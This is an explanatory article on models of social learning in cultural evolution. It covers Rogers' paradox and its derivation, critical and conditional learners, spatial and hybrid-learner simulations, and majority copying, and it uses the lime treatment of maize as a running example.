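# When copying beats working it out: models of social learning in changing environments

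## Copying a behaviour and working it out alone

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, customs and beliefs change as people pass them on. One of its oldest questions is when copying is better than working things out alone. Someone who needs to cook an unfamiliar grain, for example, can try things until something works, or watch a person who already seems to know how. Researchers build mathematical models of this choice, which is hard because the world may have changed since the other person learned.

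Individual learning, which some papers call asocial learning, means finding out what works by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. Social learning means acquiring behaviour or information from others. *Cognitive culture*, a review by Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, also includes learning from things other people have made. Copying is social learning in which the learner adopts the behaviour itself. The demonstrator is the individual whose behaviour the learner copies or interprets.

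Individual learning takes time, can be dangerous (for example, eating a root to find out whether it is poisonous), and can easily give the wrong answer after only a few trials. Social learning is usually quicker and safer because someone else has already done the testing, but Rendell and colleagues note that the information may be outdated, misleading or inappropriate. Outdated information was once right, misleading information was either never right or misread by the observer, and inappropriate information works for the demonstrator but fails for an observer whose circumstances differ.

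### A maize recipe and what there is to learn from it

Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long heated maize in water with lime (calcium hydroxide, an alkaline mineral) before grinding it into masa, the dough for tortillas. *Processing of whole maize*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a version recorded in Mexico in 1943. The cook heats one part maize in two parts of a roughly 1 percent lime solution to 80°C for 20 to 45 minutes, lets the mixture stand overnight, pours off the liquid, washes the grain two or three times and grinds it. Making tortillas this way in a village kitchen takes 14 to 15 hours in total. Bradley (2019), in *Innovative use of alkalis in the ancient Americas*, puts the first archaeological evidence of the practice on the south coast of Guatemala, between 1500 and 1200 BCE.

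People who live mostly on maize and don't treat it with alkali risk pellagra, a disease of niacin (vitamin B3) deficiency that inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. According to the review *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*, pellagra appeared in Europe only after maize did, then spread from Spain to Italy, France and further east. Europeans had adopted maize without the alkali treatment. Peres (2016), in *Malnourished*, blames cultural ignorance for the disease, although Native peoples had taught early colonists in North America how to prepare the grain.

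*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) lists the lime recipe among practices that suit local conditions in ways the people who follow them do not recognise. Such a procedure is causally opaque, meaning that it works but its users cannot tell which steps matter or why. Opacity makes a procedure fragile, because a clever newcomer may cut the steps that look useless. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* attributes a warning about this risk to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

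The opacity of these practices can be overstated, though. As FAO points out, the most obvious effect of lime is that the seed coat comes off more easily, which any cook can see. Cooks also use less lime and less heat for freshly harvested grain than for old, dry grain, so they understand something about how the process works. Mercier and Morin make a similar point in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* about cassava, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of South America let the boiled cassava sit for a few days, which removes the last of the poison. Henrich explained this step by faith in tradition, but the anthropologist who had done most of the fieldwork told Mercier and Morin that the wait also makes the bread taste and feel better. They admit that people may have acquired the taste from the tradition. Still, the example shows that a practice with a hidden benefit can survive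 because of another benefit that people notice.

So the maize recipe is opaque only in its effect on health. Generations of cooks benefited without knowing why, and nutritionists have disagreed about the reason. One camp held that lime frees niacin that raw maize keeps bound, and the other that it improves the balance of amino acids, the building blocks of protein. FAO's *Nutrient availability* describes an experiment on cats, which cannot make niacin from the amino acid tryptophan as other animals can. The cats used the niacin in raw and lime-treated maize equally well, which counts against the bound-niacin account.

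Now suppose a newcomer watches one of these cooks. There are several different things to take away.

The newcomer can use the same amount of lime as the demonstrator, heat it for the same time, wait overnight, then wash and grind. Repeating the demonstrator's actions without relying on their purpose is called action copying. The fidelity of the copy is how accurately the newcomer reproduces the steps.

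The newcomer can instead try goal copying, which means inferring what the demonstrator is trying to achieve and then finding one's own way to achieve it. The cook seems to want soft grain without its seed coat, which will make a dough that holds together. If there is no lime in the new place, an action copier cannot complete the recipe, but a goal copier can look for something else that softens the grain, perhaps wood ash.

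The newcomer can instead copy a belief about how the world works, such as "lime loosens the seed coat" or "people who live on untreated maize fall ill". A belief is useful for more than one purpose. For example, someone who holds the belief about illness can work out when the lime is needed.

Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in human social learning*, sort social learning in much the same way, from copying actions to inferring what the demonstrator believes and wants. They treat each form as a trade-off between how much thinking it takes and how flexible the result is. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, use masa as their example of a culture passing on what to do without the reason, and describe such procedures as easy to learn but inflexible. Goals transfer better to new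 circumstances, but each learner then has to work out the means individually.

The maize recipe is a good reason to doubt that goal copying is simply the smarter method and that people copy actions only when they are lazy or short of time. Someone watching the cook would infer that the goal is good dough, and a cook who has never heard of pellagra isn't trying to prevent it. A goal copier who invents a quick mechanical way to strip the seed coat will achieve everything the cook was trying to achieve but may fall ill on a maize diet, while an action copier stays healthy without understanding why the recipe works. An action can have benefits that the demonstrator didn't intend, and only the action copier is sure to get them.

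It is often hard to tell from outside which kind of learning has taken place, because both newcomers may end up with the same tortillas. Rendell and colleagues describe a two-action test that biologists use, in which a task has two equally good solutions and half the subjects watch one while half watch the other. If subjects mostly use the method they saw, that is evidence that they copied the action. Biologists call the alternative emulation, in which the observer becomes more likely to do whatever brings about a similar effect on objects. Unlike goal copying as psychologists model it, emulation defined this way does not require the observer to think about what the demonstrator wants.

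In machine learning, the counterpart of action copying is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward, or goal, that the demonstrations serve, and the system can then look for its own way to earn that reward. Inference is the more demanding approach here too. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* treats inferring mental states from visible actions as the demanding step, and gives inverse reinforcement learning as an example of how to do it.

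### How a model of learning works

In an evolutionary model of learning, the modeller lists a few strategies, such as "always learn individually" and "always copy", and specifies what each one earns, called its payoff. The modeller assumes that strategies with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation, and follows the mix of strategies until it stops changing. A mix in which no strategy can gain by becoming more common is an equilibrium.

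The economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, present one of the simplest versions of the model. The world is in one of two states, and each of two possible actions is right in one state and wrong in the other. The right action has a payoff of β and the wrong one −β. Each person chooses once in their life. Individual learners always find the right action, but learning reduces their payoff by κ, which is smaller than β, leaving them with β − κ. Copiers avoid this reduction by taking the action of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability Δ, and a fair coin toss then decides the state anew. Half of all shocks therefore leave the state unchanged, and a copier whose information dates from before a shock is equally likely to be right or wrong, for an average payoff of zero.

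Suppose β is 10, κ is 3 and Δ is 0.1. Individual learners then earn 7. A single copier among them earns 9 on average, because everyone it could copy had the right answer last generation and there is a 90% chance that no shock has occurred since. The copier earns more than the individual learners, so copying spreads.

Copying does not spread forever. As copiers become common, a copier is more likely to copy another copier, who copied another, and a shock may have gone unnoticed somewhere along that chain. The copiers' average payoff therefore falls as their share grows. If everyone copied, nobody would check the world and the payoff would be zero. The mix settles where copiers and individual learners earn the same. If the world changes too often, copying never gets started. With Δ at 0.4, the lone copier earns only 6, which is less than an individual learner earns. In general, the first copier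 gains if Δ is less than κ/β, meaning that the expected loss from stale information, Δ times β, is smaller than κ, the payoff given up by learning individually.

Here, "the environment changes" means only that the action that used to work best may no longer do so, even if the weather stays the same. The maize recipe is an example. Bradley notes that people in pre-Columbian South America grew plenty of maize but had no significant tradition of treating it with alkali, and suggests that they did not need one because they drank much of their maize as beer and lived on potatoes, quinoa, cassava and fish. If a community moved from a diet of maize to a diet like that, the recipe and the grain would be the same, but most of the nutritional benefit would be gone. A family that kept copying its grandparents would still spend 14 hours on the recipe, for a benefit it now got from fish.

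In this model the environment changes only between lifetimes, so a person who has learned the right action never needs to learn again. Giuliano and Nunn measured change between generations by averaging reconstructed temperatures and droughts within each of seventy 20-year generations, from the year 500 to 1900. They found that populations whose ancestors lived with bigger swings from one generation to the next care less about maintaining tradition today. The pattern also held among people of different ethnic origins living in the same country. The model predicts this pattern, but a correlation cannot show that the ancestors went through the process in the model.

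A learner can also be uncertain about things other than change over time. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* compared several kinds of uncertainty in one simulation. Very frequent change worked against social learning, as expected, but more options, a shorter effective lifespan or payoffs that are hard to tell apart could favour it. The common advice to copy when uncertain is therefore too coarse, because whether copying is favoured depends on the kind of uncertainty.

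The assumption that people inherit a fixed learning strategy from their parents matters less than it may seem. Giuliano and Nunn point to earlier work in which the same dynamic appears when people choose their own type with limited information about what others earn. *Unpredictable benefits of social information* lets simulated individuals adjust how much they copy based on their own experience. Fixed strategies still evolved, but only where the value of social information was predictably low or predictably high.

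Jansson (2026) explains in *Modelling cultural evolution* that if a model assumes some mechanism and produces the pattern seen in the world, that mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern, though others might do so too. The simple model above shows that copying can spread in a slowly changing world solely because it takes less effort than working things out alone, but not that this is why people copy.

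### Better for the copier, or better for everyone

"Copying outperforms individual learning" can mean two things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

"Copying beats working it out" can mean that a copier gets a higher payoff than an individual learner at the same time and place. We can call this the individual advantage. The lone copier above has it, with a payoff of 9 against the individual learner's 7, and this advantage is enough for copying to spread.

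It can also mean that a population with copiers in it earns more on average than it would without them. This is the population advantage, and it doesn't follow from the individual one. A lone copier's success adds nothing to what anyone else earns, and each further copier leaves one fewer person checking the world, which makes the copied information slightly worse for every other copier. A population of only copiers earns zero, while one of only individual learners earns 7, even though any one of those learners would have done better by copying.

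The claim that copying benefits individuals needs different evidence from the claim that it benefits the population. The individual advantage is supported if copiers take over in a simulation or if the participants who copied score highest in an experiment. Testing the population advantage requires comparing whole groups with and without copying, after the proportion of copiers has had time to settle.

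In Rogers' paradox, a result from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, copying spreads because it takes little effort, but the population's average payoff stays the same as it was without copying. The result caused surprise because most people expect copying to benefit the population as a whole. Humans copy more than any other animal and have grown to eight billion, and as Rendell and colleagues note, culture is widely thought to be the basis of that population growth.

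## Rogers' model: why cheap copying need not raise average success

Alan Rogers reached his result while writing about the dispute in the 1970s and 1980s over sociobiology, which explains social behaviour, including that of humans, as a product of natural selection. Its defenders reasoned that natural selection built the human capacity for culture, so if culture tended to leave people with fewer descendants, selection would have altered or removed that capacity. On this view, a scientist can predict behaviour from biology and ignore how customs pass from person to person. Critics replied that any biological limits on culture are too weak to matter. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, pointed out that both sides were making general claims about culture or evolution. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, can refute such a claim.

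His counterexample was the snerdwump, an invented animal that lives in a varying environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually, at some loss of fitness, and then behave in the way that suits the environment. Others copy a member of the previous generation. Rogers illustrated the choice with rats, which find out what is edible by eating things and waiting to see whether they get sick. This has let them move into many new habitats but sometimes poisons them. A rat that copied an elder's diet would run less risk but could not use any food that was new to its elders.

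Rogers made most of his argument with a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of the population that copies, and the vertical axis is payoff, meaning reproductive success. The line for individual learners is flat because their payoff doesn't depend on what others do. The line for copiers starts above it and ends below it because their information gets older as copying spreads. Where the lines cross, both types have the same payoff, which is what individual learners had before there were any copiers.

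### The mix of copiers and individual learners

Giuliano and Nunn later restated Rogers' model in simpler notation. The derivation below is theirs, except that s stands for the share of copiers. It does not depend on their findings about climate and tradition, which are in some doubt because Bertoli and colleagues reported several major inconsistencies when they tried to reproduce Giuliano and Nunn's data analysis in 2024.

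As before, β is the payoff of the right action, κ is the cost of individual learning, and Δ is the chance of a shock in each generation. An individual learner always earns β − κ.

A copier's payoff depends on how long ago somebody last checked the world. With probability 1 − s the copier has copied an individual learner, and with probability 1 − Δ no shock has happened since, so the chance of both is (1 − s)(1 − Δ). The copier may also have copied another copier who copied an individual learner, and that information is still good if two generations have passed without a shock. The chance of this is s(1 − s)(1 − Δ)². Each further copier in the chain multiplies the chance by another s(1 − Δ). Adding up this endless series gives its first term divided by 1 − s(1 − Δ). In every remaining case the information predates a shock and earns zero on average. A copier's expected payoff is therefore

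β(1 − s)(1 − Δ) / (1 − s(1 − Δ)).

At equilibrium this must equal β − κ. Multiplying both sides by 1 − s(1 − Δ) and collecting the terms in s leaves κs(1 − Δ) = κ − Δβ, so the equilibrium share of copiers is

s* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

The share is above zero only if Δ is below κ/β, the condition under which a first copier gains. The equilibrium is stable because copiers do worse than individual learners when their share is above s*, so it shrinks, and do better when it is below s*, so it grows.

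With β = 1, κ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, an individual learner earns 0.6 and a lone copier earns 0.9. When 95% of the population copies, a copier earns only about 0.31, roughly half what it would earn by learning for itself. The population settles at about 83% copiers. At that point, a copier has a 15% chance of having copied an individual learner with no shock since, an 11% chance of having fresh information through one other copier, an 8% chance through two, and so on, for a total of 60%. Copiers and individual learners therefore both earn 0.6, the same as everyone would earn if nobody copied.

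Copiers' mistakes cancel out the gain from avoiding the learning cost. Five people in six avoid that cost of 0.4, which raises the population's average payoff by 0.33. But 40% of copiers have information that predates a shock, and half of those do the wrong thing, which amounts to one person in six across the whole population. Each of them gets −1 instead of the 1 they would get for the right action, which lowers the average payoff by 0.33.

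When Δ is 0.3, a lone copier earns 0.7 and only about 36% of the population ends up copying, but everyone still earns 0.6. The same formulas give the other rows of this table, again with β = 1 and κ = 0.4.

| Chance of a shock (Δ) | Lone copier earns | Copiers at equilibrium | Average age of a copier's information | People doing the wrong thing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.85% | 666 generations | 20% | 0.6 |
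| 0.1 | 0.9 | 83% | 6 generations | 17% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 36% | 1.6 generations | 7% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | – | none | 0.6 |

A more stable environment increases the share of copiers but not average success, and making copying less demanding has the same effect. Rogers' formula allows copying to use up some of the benefit. If it uses up a tenth, 78% of the population copies, compared with 83% if it uses up none, and everyone earns 0.6 in both cases. Making individual learning less demanding does raise average success. If κ falls to 0.3, everyone earns 0.7, including copiers, who never incur κ.

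Copying could make this population better off, but only if fewer individuals did it. With 55% copiers and Δ at 0.1, copiers would earn about 0.80 and the population would average about 0.71. But copiers would then be earning more than individual learners, so they would multiply until the gain was gone. *Rapid evolution of social learning* (Franz and Nunn, 2009) compares the situation to animals that feed in groups, where some find the food and others scrounge from them. (This Nunn is the anthropologist Charles Nunn, not the economist Nathan Nunn.) Scroungers do well as long as there are enough finders.

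Copiers in Rogers' model do badly because their information is old. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (Wu, Dale and Hawkins, 2024) instead attributes their decline to cascades, in which imitation amplifies the noisy responses of a few individuals until they drown out the useful signal. That can happen in real groups, but Rogers' individual learners are never wrong and his copiers make perfect copies, so his model has no noise to amplify.

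Simulations in which chance plays a larger part give similar results. In *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023) simulated a population of only 120, in which one individual at a time dies and another reproduces. With κ at 0.4, they too found more copiers where shocks were rarer. In *Model 18*, from an online tutorial, individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time. Copiers still reach about 80% of the population, and the average payoff fluctuates around that of individual learners. Halving the cost of individual learning reduces copiers to about half the population.

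### What the model says about sociobiology

The graph showed that natural selection can produce a form of culture that doesn't raise average success. To settle the dispute over sociobiology, Rogers also wanted to know how closely behaviour would follow the environment. A biologist who ignored culture would predict that everyone does what suits present conditions. Rogers measured how well this prediction holds by the correlation between behaviour and environment, which is 1 if everyone behaves appropriately and 0 if the two are unrelated.

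When copying is free, the correlation is (1 − κ/β) / (1 − Δ). With the numbers above, it is 0.67 when Δ is 0.1 and 0.86 when Δ is 0.3. People in the faster-changing world are better matched to it because fewer of them rely on old information. Rogers inferred that neither camp's view holds in general, because biology can constrain some behaviours tightly and others hardly at all.

Rogers applied his model to two cases. The foods available to the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what to collect, and a simple evolutionary model that ignores culture had predicted their choices well. Hunting techniques are probably much easier to copy than to invent and slow to go out of date, so he expected models that ignore culture to predict them badly. He advised some scepticism about both applications, since his model is far too simple to describe human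 culture realistically. He also thought the model was a poor guide to social behaviour, such as cooperation, where the value of an action depends on how many others do the same.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Copiers produce no new information.
2. What an individual learner earns does not depend on who else learns, or how.
3. Each individual has one fixed type and either always copies or always learns individually.
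4. Copying is unselective, so a copier takes the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.

If the world sometimes changes and the more successful type in a population spreads, the population settles at the same average payoff with copiers as without them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that individual learners get the same payoff, β − κ, whatever others do. Once a mix of individual learners and copiers has settled, both types have the same payoff, so the population average is also β − κ. Nothing about the copiers affects this average, provided they have not driven out the individual learners.

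The remaining premises keep individual learners in the population. Copiers discover nothing, so they need individual learners in a changing world. If the world never changes, copiers can do without them, because the right behaviour only has to be found once. When the tutorial's simulation removes environmental change, copiers take over almost completely and average payoff rises well above that of individual learners.

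Rogers' result does not require copying to be completely unselective. Rogers noted that the copiers' payoff can follow any steadily declining curve that begins above the individual learners' line and ends below it. If copiers were somewhat better than chance at picking out individual learners to copy, their payoff would fall more slowly as they spread, and the population would settle with more copiers in it, but everyone would still earn β − κ. However, *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* describes a spatial model in which pure copying does raise average payoff under some circumstances.

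The assumption of fixed types is easier to challenge, because real animals and people can both copy and learn individually. A learner that combines the two may do better than a pure individual learner whatever the mix of types in the population. If so, pure individual learners eventually disappear, and the average is no longer tied to β − κ. The best-known example is critical social learners, who copy first and learn individually only if the copy fails. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* reports a model with a more complex environment and learners of limited mental capacity. In that model, copying raised the population's average through learners who combined both methods and could specialise.

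In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that Rogers' result holds quite generally as long as the only benefit of copying is that copiers avoid the losses of individual learning. Avoiding those losses therefore cannot by itself explain why culture helps people. They also showed that copying can raise average success if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For example, a cook who has copied a working maize recipe can experiment with just the soaking time, which is far less work than inventing the whole procedure. The amount she loses by learning individually now depends on what others have already worked out, so Rogers' premise that this loss is fixed is false in her case.

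Their reading rules out the most common explanation of why culture benefits people, which is that it saves them the effort of learning things for themselves. To make the whole population better off, copying also has to improve what people know or how easily they can check it. The same requirement applies when researchers add other kinds of learner to the model, including AI systems.

### How quickly the mix can change

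The formula for the copiers' payoff treats the share of copiers as constant while copied behaviour goes through many shocks and recoveries. Rogers justified this by assuming that genes determine who copies and that genetic evolution is much slower than cultural evolution.

The top row of the table shows how strong this assumption can be. When a shock comes once in a thousand generations on average, 99.85% of the population copies. If a shock then reverses which action is right, nearly everyone earns −1, while the few individual learners earn 0.6. If the share of copiers stayed constant, the new behaviour would need hundreds of generations to spread from those few. But individual learners would leave far more descendants than copiers during that time, so it is hard to see why the share would stay constant.

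Franz and Nunn simulated a population in which each type grows or shrinks every generation according to its payoff. They ran each combination of settings for 200,000 generations and averaged the results over the second half. In many cases the population did better than one made up only of individual learners, and the gain was larger when the right behaviour was worth more. The gain reached about 0.3% when the right behaviour added a tenth to an animal's baseline reproduction, about 15% when it doubled reproduction, and about 120% when it multiplied reproduction elevenfold.

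The population gains because it bears the burden of individual learning mostly when it needs that learning. After the environment changes, hardly anyone has the right behaviour, so individual learners do best and multiply. Their discoveries give copiers something worth copying, and copiers then multiply.

Even if copying and individual learning have the same average payoff, the population can average more than that when the share of copiers changes over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that good and bad generations alternate, and copiers get a payoff of 1 in good generations and 0.2 in bad ones. They average 0.6, which is what individual learners get in every generation. If 70% of the population copies in every generation, the population also averages 0.6. But if 90% copy in good generations and 50% in bad ones, the population averages 0.68, because more individuals copy when copying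 has a higher payoff.

Franz and Nunn found that Rogers' result is still a good approximation if the environment changes often, if the right behaviour adds little to baseline reproduction, or if learning individually reduces reproduction either very little or very much. They think most animals, early humans included, lived in environments stable enough for the gain to matter, since the climate of the last ice age changed over millennia. They admit that the other two quantities are hard to estimate. Their largest gains also require a single learned behaviour to add ten times the baseline to an animal's reproduction, which must be rare.

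Other simulations suggest the gain is easy to miss. In *Rogers' Paradox*, a textbook chapter, a thousand individuals reproduce according to their payoffs every generation, so the share of copiers can change quickly. Average payoff sometimes rises above what individual learners earn and sometimes falls far below it, but over ten runs it stays close to their level. The chapter compares the averages on a plot, where a gain of a few percent would be hard to see.

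The objection may be stronger for people than for animals. Someone who notices that the old ways have stopped working can start experimenting right away, without waiting for natural selection. If enough people do so, the share of individual learners rises just when individual learning is most useful. Rogers' formula is most reliable where habits of learning change slowly.

### Why "paradox" is too strong a word

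Copying gives an advantage to the first individuals who do it, and the advantage shrinks to nothing as more individuals copy, so the result is not contradictory. Rogers wrote in 1988 that the failure of selection to maximise average success in such cases was "hardly new", citing work going back to 1932, and he did not call the result a paradox. His new idea was that the evolution of culture was probably one of these cases.

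Rogers' later lecture *Frequency Dependent Selection* (2013) compares the snerdwumps with two other imaginary populations. In one, some squirrels have sharp claws and seldom fall out of trees. Sharp claws help a squirrel however many others have them, so the average squirrel does better as they spread. In the other, farmers live off what they grow and thieves live off what they steal from farmers. Thieves do well while they are rare, so theft can spread even though it lowers the average. Snerdwump copiers fall between these two cases because copying takes nothing from the individual who is copied, and the average ends up where it began.

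Rogers' result is surprising largely because of the word "adaptive". Franz and Nunn point out that biologists normally use it to compare individuals, whereas Rogers compared whole populations. People who expect a trait to help the whole population because it helps its first bearers are assuming that its value doesn't change as it spreads.

Rogers believed that human culture does help people, and concluded that the benefit must come from something his model leaves out. He named four possibilities. People might preferentially copy successful individuals. They might favour behaviours that work. They might improve what they have copied, so that its value grows over the generations, whereas in the model it only decays. They might also choose between copying and individual learning according to how good the available information is.

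## Learners that test what they copy or follow the majority

Rogers' copiers keep whatever behaviour they pick up, even if it plainly doesn't work. Real learners can check a copied behaviour and drop it if it fails. They can also look at several people before deciding what to copy.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added learners that check what they copy to Rogers' model. The critical social learner copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour fails. The conditional social learner starts with individual learning and copies only if that fails. According to *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012), Boyd and Richerson had already suggested in 1996 that learners could copy first and then check, though they did not call this critical social learning.

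In Enquist and colleagues' model, individual learning sometimes fails and copies are sometimes inaccurate. Critical learners always did better than pure copiers and usually better than pure individual learners. Once everyone was a critical learner, no other type could spread unless copying was very inaccurate, the environment changed very often, or copying carried a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. The success rate of individual learning had little effect on this result.

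Critical learners check what they copy, so pure individual learners can disappear and no longer hold the average payoff at β − κ. Most critical learners never incur κ, because the behaviour they copy usually works. In *Model 18*, right behaviour also becomes more common between environmental changes, because each generation of critical learners gives the next more of it to copy.

### How much a test is worth

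The calculations under this heading come from none of these papers. They put critical learners into the two-state world used above for Rogers' model. Suppose everyone is a critical learner with a perfect test, which costs c each time. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right action, so a copy fails only if the world has changed since then. The chance of that is Δ/2, because half of all shocks leave the state as it was. Everyone pays c, those whose copy fails also pay κ, and everyone finishes with the right action. The average payoff is therefore

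β − κΔ/2 − c.

With β = 1, κ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, this is 0.98 − c, compared with 0.6 under Rogers' assumptions. On average, only one person in twenty has to learn individually each generation.

Testing can help even if it reduces a learner's payoff by c, but pure copiers spread if c is large enough. A lone pure copier among critical learners skips the test and earns 0.9, so this happens when c is above 0.08. Setting the two payoffs equal shows that everyone in the resulting mix earns 1 − 1.25c. With c at 0.2, the mixed population earns 0.75, which is less than critical learners would earn alone but more than the 0.6 earned in Rogers' mix. When c reaches 0.32, testing no longer gives an advantage, and the population returns to Rogers' mix.

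With only two actions, a learner whose copy fails could switch to the other one and save κ. The critical learner makes more sense when there are many possible actions. Nearly every shock then changes which action is right, and the average falls slightly, to 0.96 − c.

All of this needs a failure that the learner can see, soon enough to do something about it, and can survive.

If the test catches only half of all failures, the average before subtracting c is still about 0.89. If it catches one in ten, the average is about 0.52, which is lower than if everyone learned individually, because the next generation copies the errors that nobody noticed. Errors in the maize recipe are hard to notice. A cook who leaves out the lime may make the dough, eat it and find nothing wrong. Pellagra takes longer to appear and has no obvious connection with the missing step.

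A delay in detecting failure matters less if changes are rare. If a failure shows only halfway through life, a learner who copied the wrong behavior earns −1 for half a life and 1 for the other half, and also loses κ, for a total of −0.4. This happens to one person in twenty, so the average is still 0.93 before subtracting the payoff lost to testing. If the failure shows only at the end of life, a critical learner earns the same as a copier, minus the payoff lost to testing. If the mistake is fatal, as when someone copies eating a poisonous root, the learner cannot learn individually afterwards.

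### Copying from neighbours

Luke Rendell, Laurel Fogarty and Kevin Laland tested these strategies in *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* by simulating 6,400 individuals on a square grid. The grid's opposite edges join, so everyone has eight neighbours. Individuals can copy either their neighbours or anyone on the grid, and their offspring can appear either next to their parents or anywhere on the grid.

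They began with only pure copiers and pure individual learners, in an environment that was the same everywhere. When individuals could copy from anyone on the grid and their offspring could land anywhere on it, the results were close to Rogers'. When copying and offspring both stayed local, copiers could take over almost completely, and the average payoff fell below that of a population of individual learners.

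This happens because copiers and individual learners compete only where they meet. A copier at the border has an individual learner next door and does very well. Copiers deep inside their own territory have only each other's old information and do badly, but no individual learners are close enough to replace them. If a mutation produces an individual learner among them, its neighbors immediately benefit from its knowledge and outcompete it. In a version of the model where survival depended on payoff, the population shrank as copying spread, sometimes to extinction.

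This result depended on offspring staying near their parents. When copying was local but offspring could land anywhere, the outcome matched that in the well-mixed population. Real populations are less rigid than the grid and less thoroughly mixed than Rogers' model, so the loss is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

Pure copying did raise the average, but only when the environment had just ten possible states and individual learning used up at least half of the maximum payoff. Wrong behaviour still earns something in this model, and more if it is nearly right. Offspring also start with their parent's behaviour, and parents tend to be individuals who were doing well, so copiers have better neighbours to copy. When Rendell, Fogarty and Laland gave newborns random behaviour instead, the gain disappeared.

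They then added critical and conditional learners and let individual learning fail half of the time. Both strategies could raise the average. Which one won depended on how often copying worked, because both give the learner two chances to get the right answer, copying and individual learning, and differ mainly in which comes first.

Suppose copying costs 0.02 and is right 90% of the time, while individual learning costs 0.2 and is right half of the time. Critical and conditional learners both end up right 95% of the time, but the average cost is 0.04 for the critical learner, which seldom needs individual learning, and 0.21 for the conditional learner. If near misses earn nothing extra, the conditional learner would do better only if copying were right less than 5% of the time.

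After failing twice, a conditional learner is left with a copied behaviour, which tends to be closer to right than a random guess, while a critical learner is left with the guess, even if the copy it rejected was better. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* therefore finds that conditional learners have more of an advantage when nearly right behaviour still brings some benefit. They also have more of an advantage when conditions differ from place to place, because a neighbour's behaviour may then suit only the neighbour. Under those conditions, critical learners typically outcompeted them only if individual learning reduced fitness roughly ten times as much as copying did.

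Pure random copying beat both strategies when individual learning took a lot of effort and was unreliable, and the environment had few possible states. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as examples. Inventing a pleasing pattern is hard, but most patterns already in use are pleasing enough, so testing a copied one brings little benefit.

### When "good enough" is too low

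In the models so far, a behaviour has been either good enough or not. Ehn and Laland looked at behaviours that people can keep improving, such as making an axe, which begins as a plain rock and later gets a sharp edge and a handle. Each improvement also makes the axe harder to copy. Rogers' result still held for pure copiers and pure individual learners.

A critical learner now has to decide what counts as a failure. If each improvement is worth as much as the last, the learner never has a reason to stop, and the strategy has no stable standard. If improvements bring smaller and smaller gains, critical learners do well, but they raise the population's average only if their standard is high. With a low standard, people copy a mediocre axe, find that it works, and stop, so nobody makes better axes for others to copy.

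In one of Ehn and Laland's examples, critical learners who accepted a single step of improvement did worse as a population than individual learners. A standard of three steps was best for the individual, while six was best for the group. This is a milder form of Rogers' problem, since the extra effort of refining an axe benefits people who didn't make the effort.

Conditional learners also raised the average in this setting. So did a third type, the individual refiner, which copies first and then always tries to improve the result, even if it already works. Refiners accumulated more improvements over the generations than any other type. Ehn and Laland speculate that our ancestors once tried things alone first, as many animals seem to, and switched to copying first when teaching and language made copying accurate enough.

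### Working out one thing and copying another

In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, Milad Kharratzadeh and colleagues gave each individual two problems, which change independently, and a limited amount of attention. Full attention to a problem guarantees the right answer, and no attention leaves a random guess. A hybrid learner puts all its attention into one problem and copies someone else's answer to the other. If half of the hybrids specialise in each problem, each half can copy answers that the other half has worked out.

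Kharratzadeh and colleagues simulated up to 300 individuals for 1,000 rounds, with 20 runs at each combination of settings. Pure copiers did best in stable environments where individual learning carried a large penalty, pure individual learners did best where the environment changed quickly and the penalty was small, and hybrids did best in between. At every setting for which they reported the difference, the average payoff was higher than individual learners alone would earn, and the gain grew with the number of possible answers. This result fits Boyd and Richerson's condition, described earlier, because copying frees attention and so makes individual learning more accurate.

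This comparison overstates the advantage of copying, because a pure individual learner in this model incurs the penalty for learning twice, once for each problem, even if it ignores one of them. The model doesn't include an individual that studies one problem and guesses at the other. Such an individual would get as many right answers as the pure individual learner but incur the penalty only once. With two possible answers, and a right answer worth twice the penalty, this would double the payoff without any copying.

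A copied answer is still more likely to be right than a guess, especially when there are many options. By the paper's formula, if the population is half one kind of hybrid and half the other, and each problem changes 20% of the time, a copied answer is right two-thirds of the time. A guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

### What the majority knows

Someone who can't test a behaviour can at least see how many people do it. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, analysed a learner who looks at three people chosen at random and does what most of them do.

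Let q be the chance that any one of the three is right. The majority is right if all three are, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The sum can be written as

q + q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

The last bracket is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below. The majority is right with probability 0.648 if each demonstrator is right with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.352 if each is right with probability 0.4. Copying the majority therefore exaggerates whatever the population already tends to do.

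The effect builds up over generations. If 60% of a population is right and everyone in each new generation copies a majority of three, the share who are right rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%, without anyone checking the environment. If only 40% are right at the start, the share falls to 10% in the same four generations.

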